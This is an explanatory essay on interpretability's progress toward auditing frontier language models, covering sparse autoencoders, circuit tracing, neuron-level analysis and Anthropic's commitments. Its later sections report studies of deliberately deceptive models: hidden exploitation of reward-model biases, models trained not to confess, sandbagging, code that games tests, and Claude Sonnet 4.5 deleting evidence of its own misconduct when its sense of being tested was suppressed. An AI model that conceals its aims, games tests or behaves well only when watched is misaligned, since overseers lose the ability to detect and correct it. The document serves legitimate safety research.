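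Amodei recommended alternating between improving Claude's training and using interpretability to test for problems. There would have to be few rounds for this to be consistent with his 2025 warning about information leaking from the test into the training. He also mentioned a hypothesis that a model's basic mechanisms began as ways of simulating characters, such as those in the novels it learned to predict. If so, researchers should be able to find something like psychological traits inside the model, and a handful of traits would be far easier to check than a billion features. Anthropic was working on ways to test the hypothesis.

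He now wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 below 10%. Thezvi agreed that interpretability was useful but said people needed to be very careful with it, in case it stopped working or they thought they knew more than they did.

Amodei's colleagues have generally made more conditional claims. *Chris Olah and Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, an AI-generated profile and so a weak source, quotes Olah as saying that if people really understood models, they might be able to tell safe models from ones that "just appear safe", and that this "would require a lot of progress". Anthropic said in an undated information sheet for businesses that the research was still in its early stages and that a lot remained to be done before the techniques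 were practically viable.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). He evidently still saw interpretability as promising. But a company close to detecting most problems reliably would have less need for new techniques, so his remark is some evidence that the goal was still far off.

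### What Anthropic has formally committed to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company plans to manage the risks of increasingly capable models. In 2025 Amodei thought it likely that interpretability scans would become a key part of testing and deploying the most capable models, such as those at the policy's high AI Safety Level 4. This forecast did not bind the company. The policy's third version leaves Anthropic considerable freedom. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside analysis, identifies three soft commitments as the most important: regular Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and points at which senior figures and the board can veto a step involving major new capabilities. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so outsiders have to take a lot on trust.

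The Roadmap did contain a dated commitment on interpretability, which appears in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or substantially changed. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target date of October 1. Part of the goal was to use interpretability in alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave and whether that fits the constitution. Anthropic aimed for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" and planned to try the assessments out on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

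Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the parts of the goal that involved interpretability, compared with high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. An audit finished after release would lose much of its purpose, because users would already be exposed to any fault it found. The commitment also allowed the company to use a model internally, on a temporary basis, before its audit was complete.

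A revision in July changed only the rules for updating the public constitution. On October 19 Anthropic retired the whole goal, without marking it as completed as it had other goals in the archive. Anthropic said it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it featured in all recent system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with its models. It had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. The Roadmap now has no goal for interpretability, and no new alignment goal has replaced the old one.

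Every recent system card includes interpretability, so Anthropic clearly uses the tools routinely. Its goal was for them to add something to behavioural testing, and it is harder to tell whether they do. Anthropic could have reported a comparison, as it did for another goal in the same Roadmap, but its update on interpretability has none. For that other goal, it had promised an automated method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. It compared the two on 8 questions for each of 3 generations of its safeguards, and the automated system won 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other.

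As of December 5, 2026, Anthropic appears not to have publicly restated, changed or dropped the 2027 goal. The Roadmap doesn't mention it, and the interpretability team's current description of its work gives no target date. On December 3 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had moved away from pursuing full understanding towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. That change affects the MRI more than the 2027 goal, since detecting many problems doesn't require a complete understanding of the model. The deadline is less than four weeks away if "by 2027" means before the year begins. If it means before the year ends, Anthropic has almost 13 months left to report what share of problems its tools detect.

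## Do features and circuits stay tractable in the largest models?

In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team reported training sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model (Bricken, Templeton et al., *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). Their largest dictionary had about 131,000 features, though they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Seven months later, the team reported a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly et al., *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). OpenAI followed in June 2024 with 16 million features for GPT-4. These results show that the method runs on large commercial models, which was uncertain in 2023, but it is much less clear how much of those models it captures.

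### How much of a model a dictionary covers

If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, the largest dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet covers at most 3% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because about 65% of those features were dead, meaning that they never became active on a large sample of text. The remaining 12 million or so are 1.2% of a billion. But the billion is only a guess, and nobody has a good way to count the concepts in a model.

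The missing concepts are mostly the rare ones. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They also measured how often a concept had to appear in the training text to have a better than even chance of being in the dictionary. The threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. With 12 million working features, a concept that appears much less than once in 12 million tokens will probably have no feature of its own.

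An autoencoder's training loss favors drawing ever finer distinctions among common concepts before giving rare ones a feature. Suppose a concept appears once in 10 million tokens, and giving it a feature would reduce the squared error by 1 each time. The average reduction is 0.0000001 per token. If the autoencoder instead used that feature to split a concept that appears once in a thousand tokens into two finer ones, and this reduced the error by only 0.01 each time, the average reduction would be 0.00001 per token, a hundred times as much.

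This is a problem for safety because a plan to hide something from developers might be active on very few of the tokens used to train the dictionary. Researchers can add text that is likely to trigger such a plan, but only if they know roughly what they are looking for. They could also train much larger dictionaries, but Anthropic said in 2024 that finding a full set of features with its methods would take far more computing power than it took to train the model.

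### Errors, splits and gaps

A dictionary can also misdescribe the concepts it does cover. The simplest failure is reconstruction error, the part of the activations that its features don't reproduce. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, so studying the features alone would miss part of what GPT-4 uses to predict text.

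Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations. The missing part therefore isn't random noise, and it could contain information the model uses.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million features, two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. The extra detail can be useful, but it means that a model may have no definite number of features. There is also no natural point at which to stop breaking features down. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it decomposed a feature for Einstein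 into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Absorption is more dangerous to an auditor, because a feature that looks reliable can miss some of the cases it should detect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encoded the initial S.

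The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "the word short" as two arrows of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. A dictionary with a separate feature for each arrow uses both, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary could instead use a single arrow of length 1 pointing halfway between them. At a strength of √2, this arrow reproduces the activations exactly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. The S feature stays in the dictionary because it is useful for other words, but it no longer activates on "short". If a feature for deception had unintended exceptions like this, its label and the examples that activate it most would not reveal them.

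Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several dictionaries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model, changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. If there is a fixed set of features to find, the method for estimating undiscovered faults would put the total at 131,000 / 0.3, or about 437,000. There may be no fixed set, because each run may divide up the same activations in its own way.

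A clear label is weak evidence that a model learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. AI labellers could describe many of the resulting features about as well as those from trained models. The text itself has patterns, and some of them remain in the activations of even an untrained network.

These failures have led some researchers to doubt the method's assumptions. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that activations encode how features combine as well as which ones are present, so a plain sum of features leaves something out. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two assumptions behind the hope that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely: that the whole computation consists of operations on features, and that each feature means something to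 people. If only the first is true, researchers could have a complete catalogue that they couldn't interpret.

### Tracing circuits

In March 2025 Anthropic moved from listing features to tracing how they interact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the kind of stand-in model described earlier, in which sparse features replace the MLPs. An ordinary autoencoder trained separately on each layer tends to find the same concept again and again, so a circuit fills up with long chains of duplicates. The cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature read from one layer and write to all the later ones. If zₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, its prediction of the MLP's output at layer ℓ is:

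m̂ℓ = D₁→ℓ z₁ + D₂→ℓ z₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ zℓ

Each D is a separate dictionary for one pair of layers, so a feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model has 16 output vectors, one for its own layer and one for each of the 15 after it.

Small errors at each layer are enough to explain why the stand-in for an 18-layer model matched the original's next token only about half the time. If each layer independently had a 96% chance of leaving the answer intact, all 18 would do so about 48% of the time (0.96¹⁸). With 100 layers, that figure would fall below 2%. Real errors aren't independent, and a better transcoder would make fewer, but a deeper model has more layers over which they can accumulate.

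*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, Haiku described carrying the one, the standard school method, so its explanation did not reveal the method it had used.

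The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs showed only a small part of what the model did. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of some tens of words. At three hours each, someone working 2,000 hours a year could study about 670 prompts and get satisfying insight from around 170. That is enough for research into how models work, but a safety audit could cover almost none of the prompts given to a model that answers millions of long ones a day. Researchers also chose the prompts behind the published successes partly because they hoped to understand them, so the success rate on a random sample of real use would probably be lower than a quarter.

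### The argument that no short description exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott thought such results showed that the field started from a false assumption. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argued that complex systems generally can't be reduced to simple mechanisms, and that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to work from the top down, as weather forecasters do when they study pressure systems rather than individual molecules. For AI, this meant studying large-scale patterns in a model's activations and learning to control them.

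Their examples included a 2023 attempt to explain how Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions. A large team spent months on this one narrow behaviour. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the attention heads that passed along the letter of the correct answer. Some of these heads seemed to represent a letter's place in the list of options, but this explanation only partly held when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

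The objection is strong against the hope that people will one day read a complete account of a frontier model. Labeling a billion features with only ten words each would produce 10 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 300 working years to read them, and the labels would not explain how the features interact.

The compressibility argument concerns the length of a model's whole description, but a long description can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory barely compresses, yet anyone can use it. Much of a language model's size probably goes on storing facts, and if those facts are stored in separate, readable pieces, an auditor could look up the relevant ones and ignore the rest. The auditor would fail if the model's behaviour depended on huge numbers of parts at once, with no small group accounting for most of the effect. Whether frontier models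 are like that is an empirical question.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the parts of neural networks had been readable all along. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view. In *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article, he and his colleagues wrote that people might be able to reverse-engineer networks completely if every neuron were meaningful and their connections formed meaningful circuits, though they knew not every neuron was meaningful. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes further evidence for that view. In a 2013 study, neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and in a 2020 study, neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average.

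In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined the original examples from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two share. In another example, a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread out into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover, but on a second look, no later neuron recovered it. They had never seen another such circuit, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

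He accepts that the last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, but blames the architecture for making the later layers learn badly. When he retrained the network with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. His smaller networks instead had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular cars in larger networks.

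Neurons in language models often look tangled for a different reason, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron, without its history, might conclude that it had two unrelated functions, though one grew out of the other.

Cammarata's headline figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open model. In current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. The model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each,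 so the poles not yet understood would number 65,000 to 130,000.

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Altman's interest was partly commercial. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

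Other researchers were much less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises some of their replies, collected by MIT Technology Review, which also interviewed Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. He also objected that it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata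 conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, so both could be right. Cammarata is counting neurons whose main job someone can name. A neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights, which fix what activates it and what it does in response, and a phrase such as "detects mentions of the Titanic" leaves out nearly all of that. Knowing the job of every employee in a company would likewise not tell you why it decided to close a factory. Hilton is estimating how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. There is no agreed way to measure this, so his 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing".

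### What the neuron experiments measured

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts the router chose, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If a few strong activations account for most of the model's performance, an interpreter can safely ignore many of the weaker ones.

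Under the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute, so a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to training the model with a little over 40% less compute. GPT-4's autoencoder caused a much larger loss, equivalent to a tenfold reduction in compute, even though OpenAI replaced activations in only one layer and the Goodfire team cut them in every layer. By this measure, the model's own neurons preserved its behaviour better than the learned dictionary did, though the two experiments used different models and kept very different numbers of parts.

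The 2.9% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. For example, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons.

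| Dense model family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite, 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the models do, which is mildly encouraging for interpretability at scale. But even the smallest of these models uses 14,000 neurons to predict one token, so following a whole computation by eye would be hard. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons depends on leaving out an expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the figure to about 18% under the same rule, or 12% with a better way of ranking neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts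 models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which had grouped similar tokens together before any neuron processed them.

Preserving every prediction is a strict test, though. An auditor usually wants to know why a model did one particular thing, and explaining that may take far fewer neurons. In November 2025 the research lab Transluce showed that circuits built from neurons could be both small and faithful to the original model.

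Some neurons that look polysemantic also turn out to do one thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's running list of activations. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but these neurons mostly represent related concepts.

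The John neuron shows why Cammarata's open question about combinations matters. Its label, "adds John", is correct and simple, but an auditor can't learn from it whether the model is thinking about hacking or the Bible, because that depends on which other neurons are active at the same time. An auditor looking for bad intentions would have the same problem, since a neuron for "keep this quiet" could be involved in planning a surprise party or concealing a theft. Readable neurons would give researchers a much better starting point than a dictionary with gaps, but they would still have to explain how the neurons combine.

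### Handing the work to AI agents

Labelling Qwen3-32B by hand would take one person about 137 working years at five minutes per pole. OpenAI first automated the job in 2023, in a project that Cammarata started, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

AI agents can now experiment on neurons instead of only guessing labels from examples. In the Goodfire study, agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and the descriptions were then tested. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's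 strong activations token by token, and the simulation replaced the real neuron. This undid 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible simulation would have.

The last result is the most convincing, because a vague label would fail that test. The 95% is easier to achieve than it looks. The word "Colorado" is enough to tell passages about Colorado from random text, but a precise description would have to separate passages that activate the neuron from similar ones that don't. The simulation test also replaced neurons one at a time. A much stronger test would replace thousands at once with simulations written from their descriptions and check whether the model still worked. If it did, Hilton's 0.01% would be hard to defend.

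Agents are also starting to choose which neurons matter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent picked neurons relevant to a safety task using their descriptions and the passages that activate them most. Automation on this scale removes the labour problem that held back circuit tracing in 2025, but it makes the results harder to trust, because people can check only a small sample of several million descriptions. If the describing model and the judging model make the same mistake, it would go unnoticed. The risk is greatest if the models doing the work have the same hidden fault as the one under study. Developers could reduce this risk by using agents from different companies, or older models that they have more reason to trust, and by planting neurons with known functions to see whether the agents describe them correctly.

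The largest models are still the least examined in public. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, but the published sparsity figures come from much smaller ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose architectures are secret. Those companies can study their own models, and Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had found a "J-space" in its language models that influences their internal reasoning. But this finding covers only one part of the models, and no company appears to have published an estimate of how much of a 2026 frontier model its features, neurons or circuits explain.

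### Models built to be legible

Developers could also train models so that their features are less entangled in the first place. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage and others at Anthropic, describes an early attempt that changed the nonlinear function in the MLPs. The share of neurons that people could readily understand rose from about 35% to 60%, with almost no loss in performance. However, the researchers suspected that some features had become harder to see, because the network could still store them at low strength across many neurons.

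In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

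To test the result, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether Python code should close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall ability. The quotation-mark circuit was small enough to describe in a few sentences. Two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and its kind, and an attention head later copies the kind to the end of the string.

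Interpretable models whose weights are mostly zero need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because today's chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. If an ordinary frontier model cost $100 million to train, an interpretable one that matched it would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. No company under commercial pressure would pay that much more to make its main product interpretable. Researchers have also had trouble keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has.

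They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, along with small linear maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. A change to a readable part of the sparse model then produces a corresponding change in the ordinary one. The first results were promising but preliminary. If the approach worked on a single dangerous capability, such as deception, developers might get a readable account of that capability without having to make the whole model sparse.

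Cammarata's retrained image model is a more hopeful comparison, because it became legible through improvements that engineers had adopted to help networks learn. If the same is true of language models, they could become more legible as a side effect of ordinary progress. His evidence is strongest in vision, where anyone can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and see what they have in common. Language models have to represent things like intentions and plans, which can't be checked by looking at pictures.

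## What problems have the tools found in real models?

A tool can help auditors long before anyone can explain a whole model, if it finds problems they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested whether tools do this on models in which they had planted faults, and during Anthropic's audits of its commercial models before release.

### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test is the red-team and blue-team exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, which Amodei cited in his essay. The red team trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems that grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases, and to hide that it was doing so.

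*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked. Training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. Someone chatting with it would see only odd habits, and a blue team had to work out the reason behind them.

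*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four blue teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

The training data may have contributed more than the weights to this apparent win for white-box methods. The fictional study was in the data, and anyone who searched for the right idea would find it. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for documents by meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He took this as a sign that interpretability was less necessary for such tasks than he had thought.

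Sparse autoencoders did help, but they may also have worked largely as a search tool. A feature for reward-model bias is most active on documents about reward-model bias, so an auditor who looks up the feature's strongest examples finds those documents. In a later version of the game, AI agents replaced the blue teams. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an autoencoder whose training data included the fictional study, but failed with one whose data left it out. The method is still useful to a company that holds its own training data, but this result is less reassuring about models whose aims aren't described in any document.

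### A benchmark of 56 models

One planted fault is a small sample, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for AI agents to audit. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, each in four ways. They trained each model to show the behaviour, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained it not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

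The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The benchmark used 16 runs per model for every tool to show how much each tool adds to ordinary testing.

| Extra tool | Kind | Successful runs |
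|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools push the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to hide the information. A helper model writes many varied prompts, and the agent sees every prompt and response. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, mostly because the agent used them too little or used them badly.

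The white-box tools were most useful on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Several tools lowered the agent's success rate by wasting its time. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. In other runs the agent had the right clue but couldn't interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder turned up a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

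Results were better in individual cases. One model was quietly sceptical about laws regulating AI, and the chat-only agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the agent found it in 8, after using features about regulation and government to decide what to ask. But two of the black-box tools with a helper model found it in 15.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the tools that read activations, because they worked from 50 generic prompts, whereas the helper model could tailor its prompts to the agent's hypotheses. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Generic prompts would reveal little of this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped to find it. But training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave unusually clear traces in its activations, which should have favoured the white-box tools.

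The models that hid their behaviour best had learned it from conversations and had the tougher training. On these models, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than about 2 points, which is the most worrying result. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that black-box tools worked better for an agent like this one, but it does little to show that they would catch a model that hides its faults well. In a separate auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

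### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on the easier task of detecting a known problem. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on their attempt to recognise prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. An ordinary linear probe could use every number in the activations, while a sparse probe could use only a few features from an autoencoder, and sometimes only one.

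The team expected the ordinary probe to win on familiar prompts and the sparse one to win on unfamiliar ones. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit accidental patterns in its training set, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to. The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different collections, using jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, because they quoted a dangerous request but asked the model to do something harmless with the text, such as put it in capitals.

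The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did worse. A sparse probe with five or more features nearly matched the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but generalized less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what was predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Nanda, who was on the team, thought so large a gap meant that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. One reader objected that the comparison was unfair. An autoencoder's copy of the activations always loses some information, so a probe on its features has less to work with, while the ordinary probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept being tested. Marks thought that even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalise better. These are reasonable objections to judging autoencoders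 in general by this result, but they aren't reasons to use the sparse probe to detect harmful requests.

Whether interpretability lost this contest depends on whether a linear probe counts as interpretability. A probe uses the model's activations, so the experiment shows that a white-box method that takes little compute can work very well on a known danger. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it found.

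The autoencoders did have one success. They showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team fixed this before the main comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets. The team thought it could probably have found the flaw in other ways with more time.

Later evidence has mostly fitted this pattern. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described sparse autoencoders as powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but the team thought researchers who already know what they want to study would do better to build a dataset of examples. Anthropic has kept working on sparse autoencoders. In *Circuits Updates* in June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

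### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The clearest use of internal evidence on a commercial model came in September 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. One test gave the model 100 honeypots, such as a chance to delete evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, while the previous model, Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%.

Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in more than 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and here it was visible in the text. Apollo Research, which tested the model from outside Anthropic, could not rule out that evaluation awareness accounted for at least part of the low rate of deception in its tests (Fortune, 2025). Nobody could tell from the transcripts whether the model behaved well because it had recognised the test.

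Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the interpretability team trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through its later training, then looked for features that had become more active by the end. On the honeypots and similar tests, several of the biggest increases were in features for fake or fictional content. In the honeypots, the team measured these features only while the model was reading the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increases.

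Another method needed only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. It exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

With α at 1, the exaggerated version of Sonnet 4.5 said more often and sooner that a scenario was a test, including in some scenarios where the real Sonnet 4.5 had not said so. This suggested that the real model might sometimes suspect a test without mentioning it.

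In the decisive experiment, the team steered the model away from each of 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness while it worked through the honeypots. Ten of the directions were autoencoder features. For the other four, the team took pairs of prompts, one describing the assistant as an AI "undergoing testing" and the other as an AI having a conversation with a user, and subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on the other.

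Steering along each direction made Sonnet 4.5 talk less about being tested. Some directions also made it misbehave, most of them in 1 to 5% of the honeypots and the strongest in 8 or 9%. To check whether strong steering had simply damaged the model, the team also steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength, which produced no misbehaviour.

In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. Normally it refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the team suppressed the testing direction, it deleted them. The refusal may therefore have depended partly on the model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested.

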